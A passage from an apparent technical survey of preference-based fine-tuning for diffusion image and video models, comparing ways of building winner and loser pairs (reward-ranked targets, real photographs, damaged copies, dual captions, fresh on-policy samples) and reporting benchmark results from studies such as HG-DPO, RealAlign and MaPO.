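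The targets can also come from a reward model. Diffusion-DRO, the method in *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback*, ranks the images in Pick-a-Pic v2 by HPSv2 score and keeps the top 500 as targets, ignoring which images users chose. It then trains SD1.5 in one continuous run instead of separate rounds, drawing new samples from the model throughout.

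Its loss has no sigmoid. Writing $\epsilon_{\text{old}}$ for the noise predicted by the copy of the model that generates the sample, the part of the loss that trains the model is

$$\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x^w_t,t,c)\|^2 - \|\epsilon_{\text{old}}(x'_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(x'_t,t,c)\|^2$$

The first term is SFT on the target, and the second pushes the model's predictions away from those of the old copy. The loss has no sigmoid to shrink the gradient, so training could widen the gap indefinitely, as in the toy example. Diffusion-DRO therefore stops training on a pair once the model ranks the target ahead of the sample by a set margin.

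The experiments update the old copy after every training step. If the code follows the published algorithm, the two networks are then identical whenever the program calculates the pushing term, so its gradient is zero. The samples still affect the threshold, which compares the model's improvement on the target with how far its predictions on the sample have drifted from the original model's. With these settings, Diffusion-DRO would amount to SFT that skips targets the model has already learned well. Its advantage over ordinary SFT would come from this skipping rather than from pushing the model away from its own samples.

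The table gives average scores on the Pick-a-Pic test prompts, without selecting the best of several images.

| Training of SD1.5 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.68 | 0.18 |
| Diffusion-DPO on human-labeled pairs | 21.00 | 0.34 |
| SPIN-Diffusion | 21.40 | 0.56 |
| SFT on the top 500 images | 21.24 | 0.76 |
| That SFT, then Diffusion-DPO | 21.31 | 0.79 |
| Diffusion-DRO on the top 500 images | 21.52 | 0.85 |

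SFT on 500 selected images gave a much higher ImageReward score than Diffusion-DPO on the full set of human-labeled pairs. This fits the idea that the quality of the target images limits how good the model can get, since SPIN-Diffusion used all the Pick-a-Pic winners, including mediocre ones. But the 500 images were selected using HPSv2, so the model also learns HPSv2's biases, and ImageReward may share some of them.

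Human ratings were less decisive. The researchers compared models on 60 prompts, with 35 people judging each pair of images. The majority preferred Diffusion-DRO to the original SD1.5 on 75% of prompts. They preferred it to the model trained with SFT and then Diffusion-DPO on 34 of the 60 prompts (56.7%), a margin that chance could explain.

### Shortcuts between the two sources

When all the winners come from one source and all the losers from another, the loss rewards anything that distinguishes the sources. Differences in content vary from prompt to prompt, so their effects on training partly cancel. A difference that appears in every pair, such as camera grain, a color cast or compression artifacts, always pushes the model in the same direction. The model may therefore lower its loss by learning these consistent differences instead of learning to draw better hands or follow prompts more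 closely.

Resolution could easily cause this. If a developer used enlarged Pick-a-Pic images as targets for SDXL, the targets would be blurry, while the losers would be sharp images at SDXL's full resolution. Training would then favor blur, which mostly cancels out when both images in a pair have it. Guidance can have a similar effect. Diffusion-DRO generates its samples without guidance, but the Pick-a-Pic app used it, so the targets may differ from the samples in vividness as well as quality.

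The gap between photographs and generated images is larger still. In *Boost Your Human Image Generation Model via Direct Preference Optimization*, Na, Kim and Lee (2024) wanted more realistic pictures of people. They fine-tuned a diffusion model on about 300,000 high-quality images of people, then applied Diffusion-DPO with the real images as winners and the model's own samples as losers. The resulting model was much worse than the one they started with. PickScore fell from 21.74 to 17.93, and FID rose from 37.3 to 112.7.

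One of their measures estimates sharpness from abrupt changes between neighboring pixels, and it nearly doubled, from 18.7 to 36.3, as the images deteriorated. This suggests that the model may have taken a shortcut, learning that real photographs contain more fine detail and adding detail regardless of what it depicted. Na and colleagues themselves attribute the failure more generally to the size of the gap between real and generated images, including differences in pose and composition.

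The failure isn't inevitable, since Zheng and colleagues also trained on real images against a model's own samples and improved FID. Their loss scores each image separately, so it rises if the model gets worse at denoising real images. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the real image and the model's sample, so it can fall even when the model gets worse at denoising real images. The two studies also used different models and settings, so the form of the loss is only a possible explanation for their different results.

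Na and colleagues solved the problem by introducing real images gradually, in a method called HG-DPO:

- In the easy stage, both images come from the model. The winner has the highest PickScore among 20 candidates and the loser has the lowest.
- In the normal stage, the winner starts as a real photograph. The program adds noise to it and has the model reconstruct it, which preserves the pose and composition but replaces much of the texture. The loser is the winner from the easy stage.
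- In the hard stage, the winner is a photograph reconstructed after only a little noise, so it is nearly identical to the original. The loser is the winner from the normal stage.

By the hard stage, both images derive from the same photograph. They share a pose and composition, so they differ mostly in fine detail.

| Training | PickScore | FID | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on real images (starting point) | 21.74 | 37.3 | 18.7 |
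| Real winners and generated losers from the start | 17.93 | 112.7 | 36.3 |
| Easy stage | 22.54 | 36.0 | 19.6 |
| Easy and normal stages | 22.54 | 26.1 | 25.5 |
| All three stages in order | 22.47 | 28.7 | 30.1 |
| All three stages' pairs mixed together | 21.32 | 57.1 | 9.5 |
| Easy stage, then SFT on the hard-stage winners | 21.86 | 35.2 | 23.1 |

The easy stage, which used generated images as winners, raised PickScore but barely changed FID. The model's images became more appealing but not much more like photographs, as one would expect if the winners limit how realistic the outputs can become. FID fell substantially only after training began to use real images as winners. SFT on the hard-stage winners had little effect on FID, so the losers contributed something that imitating the winners alone did not.

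The order of the stages also mattered. Training on all the pairs mixed together left the model worse than it started, which is clearer evidence for a curriculum than the experiments by Croitoru and colleagues. Leaving out the easy stage also harmed the model, which had a PickScore of 19.84 and an FID of 72.3.

Even when both images in a pair come from the same source, the pairs can teach an unwanted color cue. When Na and colleagues used the best and worst of 20 candidates in the easy stage, the trained model's colors shifted noticeably. Pairs from two candidates caused a much smaller shift but improved the images less. Na and colleagues kept the 20 candidates and added a penalty for moving the average values in the model's internal representation of an image away from those of the original model. The penalty removed most of the color shift and kept nearly all of the PickScore gain.

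Two other studies use real material as winners. *RealDPO* (2025) does this for video, with a reference model that changes during training. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) tests the idea on a model that both interprets images and generates them from discrete tokens instead of by diffusion. The CLIP score fell from 26.87 to 26.74 with 288 pairs of real and generated images, and to 26.71 with 153 pairs in which both images came from the model. The paper concludes that the gap between real and generated images wasn't the main reason the model failed to improve. These results are weak evidence about whether the gap harms diffusion models, because the study used few pairs and a different kind of generator.

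Giving both images the same size, compression and other processing removes some of the cues that distinguish the two sources. The hard stage of HG-DPO goes further by also passing the winner through the model's own denoising process. Na and colleagues found that these lightly reconstructed photographs worked better as winners than the untouched originals, even though the two look almost identical.

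## Losers made by damaging a good image

The last stage of HG-DPO pairs two versions of one photograph. In other methods, a program takes a good image as the winner and damages part of a copy to make the loser. As in self-play, nobody has to compare the two images.

Suppose a developer wants a model to draw better hands. Two independent samples for "a violinist on stage" may differ in the hands, but also in the violinist's age, lighting, camera angle and curtain color. A single label covers all of these differences. The irrelevant differences should partly cancel over many pairs, but some tend to accompany good hands. For example, a distant camera makes hands small and hides their faults, so the model may learn to draw distant violinists. If the loser is instead a copy of the winner with a sixth finger added, the extra finger is the only difference the label can reflect.

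### Matched backgrounds

Reddy, Malhi and colleagues (2026), in *Di3PO*, explain the advantage through the gradient. If the program adds the same noise to both images, the noisy versions are identical wherever the originals are. The network's predictions there are nearly identical too, so the push toward the winner and the push away from the loser almost cancel, and the rest of the update comes from the part that differs. The cancellation isn't exact, because the network uses the whole picture to predict each part. With separate noise for each image, as in Karthik and colleagues' version of the loss, the cancellation holds only on average.

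The researchers tested this on spelling. They took a set of words, changed 20% of the letters in each, and asked Imagen 3, a Google image generator, for wide two-panel pictures with the correct word on the left, the misspelled one on the right, and the same background in both. A program cut each picture in two, and a vision-language model checked that the backgrounds matched and the words differed. This produced 300 pairs. For comparison, they also trained SDXL on pairs of images that came from separate prompts and had different backgrounds.

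| Training of SDXL | Word error rate on 2,000 prompts |
|---|---|
| None | 72.2% |
| SFT on the winners | 72.1% |
| DPO, different backgrounds | 74.5% |
| DPO, matched backgrounds | 64.6% |

With different backgrounds, DPO made the spelling slightly worse. SFT changed nothing, so the improvement with matched backgrounds didn't come from imitating Imagen's lettering. SDXL still got almost two thirds of the words wrong. The same pairs lowered SD3's error rate from 67.6% to 57.6%.

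### RealAlign

*When Preference Labels Fall Short* uses damaged copies to improve image quality in general. Its method, RealAlign, builds pairs from the professional photographs in HPDv3:

1. From 25,096 photographs, a program keeps the 10,475 with above-average colorfulness.
2. A network called U²-Net finds the salient region of each photograph, which is the part that draws the eye. An inpainting model based on SD1.5 repaints this region from the photograph's caption. The model is weak, so the new region often has poor texture or distorted shapes, or fits the caption badly.
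3. The program drops every pair in which the photograph's PickScore isn't at least 0.02 higher than the repainted copy's. Of the remaining 4,041 pairs, it keeps the 512 whose photographs have the highest PickScores.

The 0.02 threshold alone removes 61% of the candidates, so repainting with a weak model often fails to produce an image with a clearly lower PickScore.

Training has two stages. The first uses the Diffusion-DRO loss to move the policy toward the photographs, because they are otherwise too unlike the policy's own images. The second runs Diffusion-DPO on the 512 pairs, using the model from the first stage as both the starting point and the reference.

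The table compares RealAlign with Diffusion-DPO on 851,000 human-labeled pairs from Pick-a-Pic v2. DeQA scores perceptual image quality. The SD1.5 scores are for Pick-a-Pic test prompts, and the Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scores are for DrawBench prompts. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium is a successor to SD3-Medium.

| Model and training | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv3 | DeQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
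| SD1.5, none | 20.65 | 0.16 | 5.98 | 3.70 |
| SD1.5, 851,000 human-labeled pairs | 21.03 | 0.33 | 6.80 | 3.78 |
| SD1.5, 512 RealAlign pairs | 21.04 | 0.38 | 7.33 | 3.96 |
| SD3.5 Medium, none | 22.42 | 0.79 | 10.03 | 4.09 |
| SD3.5 Medium, 851,000 human-labeled pairs | 22.70 | 0.97 | 10.79 | 3.96 |
| SD3.5 Medium, 512 RealAlign pairs | 22.80 | 1.08 | 12.77 | 4.26 |

RealAlign roughly matches Diffusion-DPO on PickScore and clearly beats it on HPSv3 and DeQA. The HPSv3 result probably overstates RealAlign's advantage, because HPSv3 was trained on HPDv3, in which people compared photographs from this same collection with generated images. HPSv3 may therefore give higher scores to images that resemble its training data.

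The 512 pairs also depend partly on human labels, because PickScore was trained on the preferences of Pick-a-Pic's users. Without filtering or selection, RealAlign's PickScore on SD1.5 was 20.88 and its ImageReward score was 0.22, both below Diffusion-DPO's. Selecting the top 512 pairs by PickScore accounted for most of the difference, while the colorfulness and damage filters added little. Using 512 pairs instead of 256 improved most scores, but using more than 512 brought only small further gains.

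In a user study, 18 people compared images from the versions of SD3.5 Medium on 60 prompts. Overall, they preferred RealAlign to the original model and to Diffusion-DPO. Although RealAlign's winners were photographs, it also did well on the 30 prompts for anime and concept art, where the majority chose it over the original model 22 times and over Diffusion-DPO 19 times. The second result could easily be due to chance.

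### What the photographs and the damage contribute

The researchers varied both the training stages and the images on SD1.5.

| Version of RealAlign | PickScore | HPSv3 | DeQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 20.87 | 6.83 | 3.75 |
| Second stage only | 20.74 | 6.11 | 3.93 |
| Both stages | 21.04 | 7.33 | 3.96 |
| Both stages, losers generated from the caption alone | 21.05 | 7.09 | 4.00 |
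| Both stages, winners from Pick-a-Pic | 21.26 | 7.85 | 3.68 |
| Both stages, winners from Civitai | 21.57 | 8.67 | 4.01 |

The first stage, which moves the model toward the photographs, gives most of the gain in HPSv3, while the second, which uses the damaged copies, gives nearly all of the gain in DeQA. The damaged copies add 0.50 to the HPSv3 score when used after the first stage and 0.13 when used on their own.

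The fourth row is some evidence against the idea that the images should differ in only one fault. In this version, SD1.5 generated a whole new image from each photograph's caption, so the loser shared no layout or background with the winner, and the results were about as good. However, repainting the main subject doesn't isolate a particular fault either, and RealAlign aims at general quality, which many differences affect. Matching the rest of the image should matter more when the goal is as narrow as spelling or hands.

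Scores on all six automatic measures were higher when the winners were popular images from Civitai, a website where people share AI-generated images, than when they were photographs. Pick-a-Pic images also beat photographs on five of the six, but they left DeQA slightly below its starting value of 3.70, which fits the visible artifacts in many of them. Most of the scorers learned largely from choices between generated images, so they may undervalue what a model learns from photographs. The user study didn't include the Civitai version, so it doesn't show whether people would prefer that version to the one trained with photographs.

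### Damaged hands and faces

Anatomy is a better test of local damage, because anatomical faults are specific and easy to notice. *Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses generated images of people as winners. The researchers extracted the pose from an existing picture as a skeleton of joints and had a version of FLUX generate a new person in that pose. Annotators then removed images with implausible bodies.

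The program damaged some of the remaining images by cutting out a region, such as a hand, and having an inpainting model redraw it with a requested error. It damaged the others by moving or reconnecting joints in the skeleton and generating the image again with the same caption. Eleven people checked about 25,000 candidate pairs and kept 10,652 in which the winner looked sound, the loser had an obvious anatomical fault, and the rest of the picture had hardly changed.

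To find out whether this effort pays off, Li and colleagues compared four ways of building pairs. They used the same prompts, number of pairs and training settings each time, with ordinary DPO:

- **Two samples:** The model generates two independent images, and a reward score decides the winner.
- **Best and worst:** The winner and the loser are the highest- and lowest-scoring images from a larger group, as in the easy stage of HG-DPO.
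- **Damaged photographs:** The winner is a real photograph of a person, and the loser is a copy with a local anatomical fault.
- **Damaged generated images:** The winner is one of the checked generated images, and the loser is a damaged copy.

Gemini 3 Pro, a vision-language model, then looked for severe anatomical errors in images generated from 500 new prompts.

| Pairs | FLUX.1-dev, images with errors | SDXL, images with errors |
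|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.7% | 87.3% |
| Two samples | 41.5% | 82.3% |
| Best and worst | 37.1% | 80.4% |
| Damaged photographs | 35.6% | 78.3% |
| Damaged generated images | 29.3% | 77.5% |

The order is the same for both models. For FLUX, training on pairs of independent samples barely reduced errors, while using damaged generated images as losers removed nearly a third of them. SFT on the same generated winners only reduced FLUX's error rate to 39.1%, so most of the improvement came from the losers.

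However, the damaged pairs differ from those in the first two strategies in two ways. Their images differ in only one region, and their labels are about anatomy by design. In the first two strategies, the winner was chosen by reward score, and general reward models are unreliable for assessing malformed bodies. HPS, for instance, was little better than chance in Hong and colleagues' artifact test. A fifth strategy, in which people chose the better-formed body from two independent samples, would show how much each property contributes.

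Generated winners beat photographs by 6.3 points on FLUX but only 0.8 on SDXL. Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to generated winners being closer to what the model produces. This would explain the difference between the two models, because FLUX generated the winners and they match its images much better than SDXL's.

### When the copy is too similar

The pairs that fixed the hands in FLUX's images also made the images worse overall. FLUX's HPSv3 score fell from 10.31 to 9.68 with ordinary DPO. Fu and colleagues' calculation predicts this danger for pairs of similar images.

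Li and colleagues changed the loss in two ways. First, they gave errors inside the damaged region 11 times the weight of errors elsewhere. Second, they replaced the sigmoid with a target for the gap between the two images:

$$\big(s(x^l) - s(x^w) - \tau\big)^2$$

Here $s$ is again the policy's denoising error minus the reference's, but with the extra weight on the damaged region. The gradient is zero when the gap reaches $\tau$, which is 0.01 for FLUX, and if the gap is larger, the gradient narrows it. Ordinary DPO keeps widening the gap. At the loss scale of 100 that the researchers used for it, a gap of 0.01 still leaves a gradient weight of 0.27, more than half the initial value.

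| Loss, FLUX.1-dev | Images with errors | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 29.3% | 9.68 |
| Extra weight on the damaged region | 28.3% | 9.72 |
| Target for the gap | 33.7% | 10.36 |
| Both changes | 28.9% | 10.36 |

The target restored overall quality, and the extra weight kept the correction focused on anatomy. Stopping ordinary DPO earlier or raising its loss scale also protected quality but left more anatomical errors. Human raters found errors in 26.8% of FLUX images from the version with both changes, down from 45.2% for the original model. For SDXL, the rate fell from 97.5% to 85.7%.

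*Seeing Through Preferences* shows that training can go badly when the damage is too slight. Its method, PrefLens, makes 100 damaged copies of each human-preferred image in Open-image-preferences. It applies 3 to 11 random distortions to each copy, such as noise, color changes, warping, blur, JPEG compression and the removal of a region. It then places the copies on a two-dimensional map using their ImageReward and aesthetic scores, drops those too close to the original, and selects a varied set from the rest as losers.

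The researchers compared this with AugMix, a set of distortions that developers use to make image classifiers more robust. The table gives the share of Pick-a-Pic prompts on which DPO-trained SDXL beat the original SDXL, averaged over five scorers.

| Losers | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| The images people rejected | 47.3% |
| One AugMix copy per winner | 20.0% |
| Several AugMix copies per winner | 31.5% |
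| All of PrefLens's damaged copies | 70.4% |
| PrefLens's selected copies | 73.7% |

Many of the AugMix copies looked almost the same as the originals, and training on them ruined SDXL. On SD1.5, the same kind of pairs left the win rate near 50%, so the harm depends on the model. PrefLens had many more pairs than the human-labeled set, which gives it an advantage over the first row, but the AugMix results show that extra copies alone don't help. Two of the five scorers were also used to select PrefLens's losers, but human judgments agreed with the scores. Three people ranked images from the original SDXL, the version trained on human-rejected images and the PrefLens version, and put PrefLens first on 60% to 69% of prompts, depending on the benchmark.

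### A separate caption for each image

One can also sharpen the contrast by changing the text. In an ordinary pair, both images share a prompt, even if the loser ignores half of it. Saeidi, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Caption Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models*, give each image its own caption and use that caption when computing its denoising errors. They tried three ways of writing the captions for 20,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic v2:

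- A vision-language model describes each image.
- The winner keeps the original prompt, and a paraphrasing model alters the prompt for the loser.
- A vision-language model describes both images, and the paraphrasing model then alters the loser's description.

The winners' average CLIP score was only 1.3 points higher than the losers' with the original prompts, but 4.3 points higher with descriptions from the model LLaVA.

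The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 2.1. GenEval is a benchmark that checks whether images contain the right objects, numbers and colors.

| Training | PickScore | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.30 | 0.478 |
| Diffusion-DPO, original prompts | 20.36 | 0.486 |
| Diffusion-DPO, the winner's description for both images | 20.40 | 0.496 |
| A description of each image | 20.46 | 0.497 |
| Original prompt and altered prompt | 20.28 | 0.491 |
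| Descriptions, with the loser's altered | 20.57 | 0.510 |

The third row controls for the better captions, because LLaVA's descriptions are twice as long as the original prompts. Better captions alone account for about a fifth of the best version's PickScore gain over Diffusion-DPO and about two fifths of its GenEval gain. The rest comes from treating the two images differently. Altering the captions more strongly improved the results up to a point, then made them worse.

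The method departs from DPO's derivation, in which the term $Z(c)$ cancels only because both images share a prompt. With two captions, a difference between two such terms remains, and the new loss omits it. Training can also push the model away from a correct match between text and image when the loser's caption is accurate. For example, if the prompt asks for two owls and the loser shows three, its caption may read "three owls". Altering the caption makes it fit the loser less well, which may be why the third way of writing captions worked best.

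*Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* (2025) uses one image instead of two and pairs it with a matching and a mismatched caption, so only the text differs.

### Repairing the loser

A pair can also start from a bad image. *D-Fusion* (Hu, Zhang and Kuang, 2025) begins with two samples for the same prompt, one that matches it well and one that doesn't. For "a monkey eating a sandwich", the poor sample might show a monkey with nothing in its hands. *D-Fusion* then generates a third image from the poor sample's initial noise. At each denoising step, it finds the area where the good sample shows the things named in the prompt and feeds the good sample's internal features into that area of the new image. The result keeps much of the poor sample's appearance but includes the sandwich, and it becomes the winner in a pair with the poor sample as the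 loser.

Hu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 40 prompts each for activities, attributes and positions. On new prompts of the same types, training on repaired pairs raised the CLIP score about four times as much as training on ordinary pairs. Both gains were small. For positions, the score rose from 0.3213 to 0.3230 with ordinary pairs and to 0.3276 with repaired ones. CLIP also supplied the training labels, but 22 human raters also judged that images from the model trained on repaired pairs matched their prompts best.

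### Missing faults and telltale traces

A developer who inserts damage has to guess which mistakes the model makes, whereas with repair the loser contains a mistake the model actually made. Reddy and colleagues chose their misspellings because SDXL tends to repeat or omit letters, and they note that another model may fail differently. Li and colleagues showed that their damaged hands and faces resemble real failures, but they don't claim to cover every kind. *Seeing Through Preferences* acknowledges the same limit for its fixed set of distortions. A model trained against extra fingers may learn little about shadows that fall the wrong way unless the developer includes those too.

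Work on video has the same problem. *Discriminator-Free Direct Preference Optimization for Video Diffusion* (2025) makes losers by reversing real videos, shuffling their frames or adding noise, but a video generator's typical errors may look quite different. *GenLPO* (2026), a method for driving videos, instead searches the model's own output for mismatched objects and inconsistent geometry and builds its pairs around those regions.

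The other risk is that the policy learns a shortcut, as in self-play. If an inpainting model has edited every loser and no winner, the policy may only learn to avoid traces of inpainting, such as a faint seam or unusually smooth texture. *DenseDPO* (2025) reports a similar failure in video. The researchers made both videos in a pair by adding noise to the same real video and having the model reconstruct it. When they used different amounts of noise for the two videos, the DPO loss fell quickly, but the generated videos didn't improve. They suspect the model had learned to recognize statistical traces of the noise setting.

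None of the image studies tests directly for such traces. In the anatomy comparison, generated winners worked better than photographs, which is what one would expect if the traces matter, since a redrawn hand stands out more in a photograph than in a fully generated image. Di3PO avoids inpainting but always takes the winner from the left panel, so any consistent difference between Imagen's left and right panels could serve as a cue. Altering the skeleton is safer, because the same generator then draws both images in full. For inpainted pairs, a developer could redraw the same region in the winner, so that both images carry the traces, and keep only the pairs in which the redrawn winner has no fault.

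## Distribution shift and fresh samples from the current model

A developer who damages good images to make the rejected half of a pair has to guess which mistakes the model makes. New samples from the model contain its actual mistakes, which change during training. Most preference datasets don't reflect those changes, because developers collect the pairs before training starts. *SAIL* (2026), which presents a method in which the diffusion model ranks its own new images, describes the result as a growing divergence between the model's behavior and its training data.

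### Three different gaps

"Distribution shift" can refer to a gap between the pairs and the starting model, the current policy or the reference model.

Many of the images in Pick-a-Pic's pairs came from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Dreamlike Photoreal, so they differ from SDXL's own images even before training starts. A developer can avoid this mismatch by generating the images with the starting model. The SDXL-only version of Syn-Pic shows that even a fixed set of such pairs can improve a model.

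A fixed dataset that matches the starting model's outputs matches them less well as training changes the model. Suppose the model draws bad hands in half of its images at first and in a tenth of them after 1,000 steps. The dataset still contains as many pairs about hands as before. If the model has meanwhile started to oversaturate colors, the dataset may contain no pair that corrects this.

The reference model also matters because DPO measures all change against it. The policy and the reference are identical at the first step, so pairs that match one also match the other. As training changes the policy, fresh samples keep the pairs close to it, but if the reference stays fixed, the new pairs become less and less like the reference's own images. Replacing the reference with the latest policy removes this mismatch but doesn't update an old set of images.

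### Why training on old images may not change new ones

During training, the model receives noisy versions of the dataset images, whereas during generation it receives its own partly denoised images. Under heavy noise the two look much alike, so an old pair can still help the model learn about composition. Under light noise, each noisy image is close to one particular finished image, so the two can differ. For example, training on a soft, low-resolution portrait of a kind the model no longer produces improves its predictions for inputs it rarely receives during generation. The loss falls, but the model's own images change only to the extent that this improvement generalizes to the inputs it does receive.

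Research on language models supports a stricter version of this point. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that a DPO step doesn't change the probability of an answer that can't occur in the pairs. This doesn't quite hold for a real network, because all of its outputs depend on the same weights, but the resulting changes to other answers can be harmful. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) points out that DPO often lowers the probability of both answers in a pair, and the lost probability moves to answers outside the dataset. With fixed pairs, training includes no check on whether those answers are any good. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) also notes that DPO has no theoretical guarantee that a lower loss means a higher expected reward.

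### When the reference favors the wrong image

Hong, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Margin-aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models without Reference*, studied the gap between the pairs and the reference, which they call reference mismatch. The DPO loss rewards the policy for satisfying

$$\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w \mid c)}{p_\theta(x^l \mid c)} > \log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l \mid c)}$$

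The policy therefore has to favor the winner more than the reference does, but it can do so while still favoring the loser. Suppose the winner is pixel art and the loser is a realistic picture, and the reference's denoising errors are 0.100 on the winner and 0.080 on the loser. If training brings the policy's errors to 0.098 and 0.081, then at a loss scale of 1000 the sigmoid's argument is 3 and the loss is down to 0.049. The policy still denoises the realistic picture much better, so it will probably keep making realistic pictures.

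The opposite mismatch occurs when the reference model already strongly favors the winner. The policy then ranks the pair correctly before training, and Hong and colleagues argue that DPO adds little in this case.

Each case had its own dataset, built from 1,000 Pick-a-Pic prompts and images generated by SDXL. In the style dataset, the winning image's prompt began with an instruction such as "Pixel art style image." and the losing image's prompt began with "Realistic 8k image." A model trained on these pairs should draw pixel art even when the prompt names no style. Diffusion-DPO hardly changed SDXL's style. In the cartoon version of the test, lowering the loss scale from 2500 to 1000, 500 or 50, which in theory lets the model move further from the reference model, produced only faint cartoon features.

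MaPO has no reference model. Its loss combines ordinary SFT on the winning image with a term that widens the gap between the policy's own errors on the winning and losing images. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4o preferred MaPO's images to those from Diffusion-DPO and from SFT more than 73% of the time for the cartoon style and nearly always for pixel art. In another dataset, the losing images came from prompts with an added request for sexual content. On prompts chosen to provoke unsafe images, GPT-4o judged MaPO's images safer than Diffusion-DPO's 87% of the time.

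MaPO removes the reference model and adds an SFT term, so these results don't show how much of the problem the reference model alone caused. Testing Diffusion-DPO with the same SFT term would help to separate the two effects. Hong and colleagues also trained on all of Pick-a-Pic v2, where they expected only a mild mismatch. MaPO reached an average PickScore of 22.5 and an HPSv2.1 score of 31.2, about the same as Diffusion-DPO's 22.7 and 31.1. The difference was larger on Imgsys, a public leaderboard where anonymous users compared images from 25 models. MaPO ranked 7th and Diffusion-DPO 20th.

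The style dataset also shows that using the model's own images doesn't always prevent a mismatch. SDXL generated every image in the dataset with an instruction that the training prompt left out, and it would seldom have generated those images without that instruction.

### How on-policy training works

Hu and colleagues, who proposed training on judged pairs of the policy's own images, describe a complete procedure. Each training step goes as follows:

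1. The program draws a batch of prompts, and the current policy generates eight images for each one. It uses only 10 denoising steps per image to save time.
2. Five scorers (PickScore, HPSv2, CLIP, the aesthetic score and ImageReward) each rank the eight images, and the program averages the ranks.
3. The image with the best average rank becomes the winner, and the one with the worst becomes the loser.
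4. The program adds noise to both images and updates the policy with a DPO-style loss.
5. The updated policy generates the images for the next batch.

Ordinary online DPO keeps the starting model as the reference throughout. Other versions replace it with the latest policy, after each round or gradually.

The amount of computation depends mainly on how often the program generates new images. As an example, a training run might have 1,000 steps, with 128 pairs per step and eight candidates for each pair. A fixed dataset of 5,000 prompts then requires 40,000 images, rebuilding it before each of four rounds requires 160,000, and making new pairs at every step requires 1,024,000. The table gives the number of times the network has to run to generate these images without guidance. Using guidance would double the figures.

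| When the program makes pairs | Images | Network runs, 50 denoising steps | Network runs, 10 denoising steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 40,000 | 2.0 million | 0.4 million |
| Before each of four rounds | 160,000 | 8.0 million | 1.6 million |
| At every training step | 1,024,000 | 51.2 million | 10.2 million |

The training updates take about as much computing as 1.0 million runs of the model, if updating the policy on an image takes three times the computing of a plain run. Generating fresh samples at every training step would therefore take about 50 times as much computing as the updates if each image takes 50 denoising steps, and about 10 times as much if it takes 10. Scoring would add to this, since five scorers would each have to rate about a million images.

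Training on each pair more than once before discarding it reduces the number of images that the model must generate. Using each new pair at five noise levels instead of one requires only a fifth as many images for the same number of updates. The pairs are slightly out of date by the last update, but far less so than a fixed dataset would be.

### Results with fresh pairs

Few experiments isolate the effect of fresh images. *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (2025) listed controlled comparisons of online and offline methods as future work. SPIN-Diffusion improved with a second round of training, but that round changed the reference model as well as the losing images. Hu and colleagues compared online DPO with several other ways of training SD1.5. The table shows how often each trained model beat the original SD1.5 on Pick-a-Pic's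 test prompts, according to five scorers.

| Training of SD1.5 | PickScore | HPSv2 | CLIP | ImageReward | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 77.4% | 82.5% | 60.0% | 81.0% | 73.4% |
| Online SFT on the winners | 40.4% | 46.6% | 55.0% | 53.2% | 59.3% |
| SPIN-Diffusion | 81.3% | 77.4% | 44.7% | 69.9% | 85.4% |
| SePPO | 82.7% | 84.5% | 55.0% | 75.3% | 80.6% |

Online DPO improved the model according to every scorer, with win rates from 60.0% on CLIP to 82.5% on HPSv2. However, the same five scorers had labeled the online pairs, so the model was trained on the criteria used to test it. A win rate against the original model also doesn't show how much of the gain came from fresh images. In a controlled test, the starting model would generate eight images per prompt, and the same five scorers would label them to form pairs. One copy of the model would train on those pairs throughout,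 and another would train on pairs rebuilt from its own output.

The SFT result shows how much the losers contribute. SFT on the online winners lowered SD1.5's PickScore and HPSv2 scores, and SDXL's average win rate against its original version was only 43%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the winners were poor images to imitate because the policy made them in 10 denoising steps. DPO still improved the model with the same kind of images, because both images in a pair have the flaws of 10-step generation and those flaws mostly cancel out.

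SePPO and SPIN-Diffusion take their winners from Pick-a-Pic and only their losers from the model. Both beat online DPO on the aesthetic score and PickScore but did worse on CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. The Syn-Pic result was similar: SDXL learned to follow prompts from its own images but needed other generators' images to improve how its output looked. The comparison with online DPO is loose, because Hu and colleagues used the public versions of SePPO and SPIN-Diffusion, which had their own training settings, and only the online pairs were labeled with the help of CLIP.

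In language models, the value of on-policy pairs depends on the model. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *InCo-DPO* that Gemma-2, which was already extensively fine-tuned, won 68.4% of comparisons on a chat benchmark after training on its own answers and 65.8% after training on answers from the stronger Qwen2.5. A lightly tuned version of Mistral did better with Qwen's answers than with its own. A weak model's best answer may still be poor, so better examples from elsewhere can help more than the mismatch hurts. The same may apply to image models, since SD1.5 is much weaker than SDXL.

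### Half-online pairs and large pipelines

A pair can also combine a stored image or video with a new sample. *Diffusion-APO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this half-online DPO and uses it in a pipeline at Alibaba to fine-tune Wan2.2, a model that generates video from an image and a prompt. People have marked each stored video as good or bad. The policy's new video becomes the loser if the stored one is good and the winner if it is bad. As in self-play, nobody compares the two videos, so the label is wrong whenever the new video is better than a good stored one or worse than a bad one.

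The pipeline also has an online stage and an offline stage. In the online stage, the policy generates two new videos from different random noise, and a vision-language model picks the better one. The vision-language model was trained on human comparisons, with an emphasis on realism and undistorted shapes. The table shows the share of videos with visible distortions.

| Stage | Source of the pairs | Distorted videos afterward |
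|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 14.0% |
| Online DPO, 300 iterations | Two new videos, labeled by the judge | 7.5% |
| Half-online DPO, 300 iterations | One new video and one of 30,000 stored ones | 7.5% |
| Offline DPO, 300 iterations | 50,000 pairs labeled by people | 5.0% |
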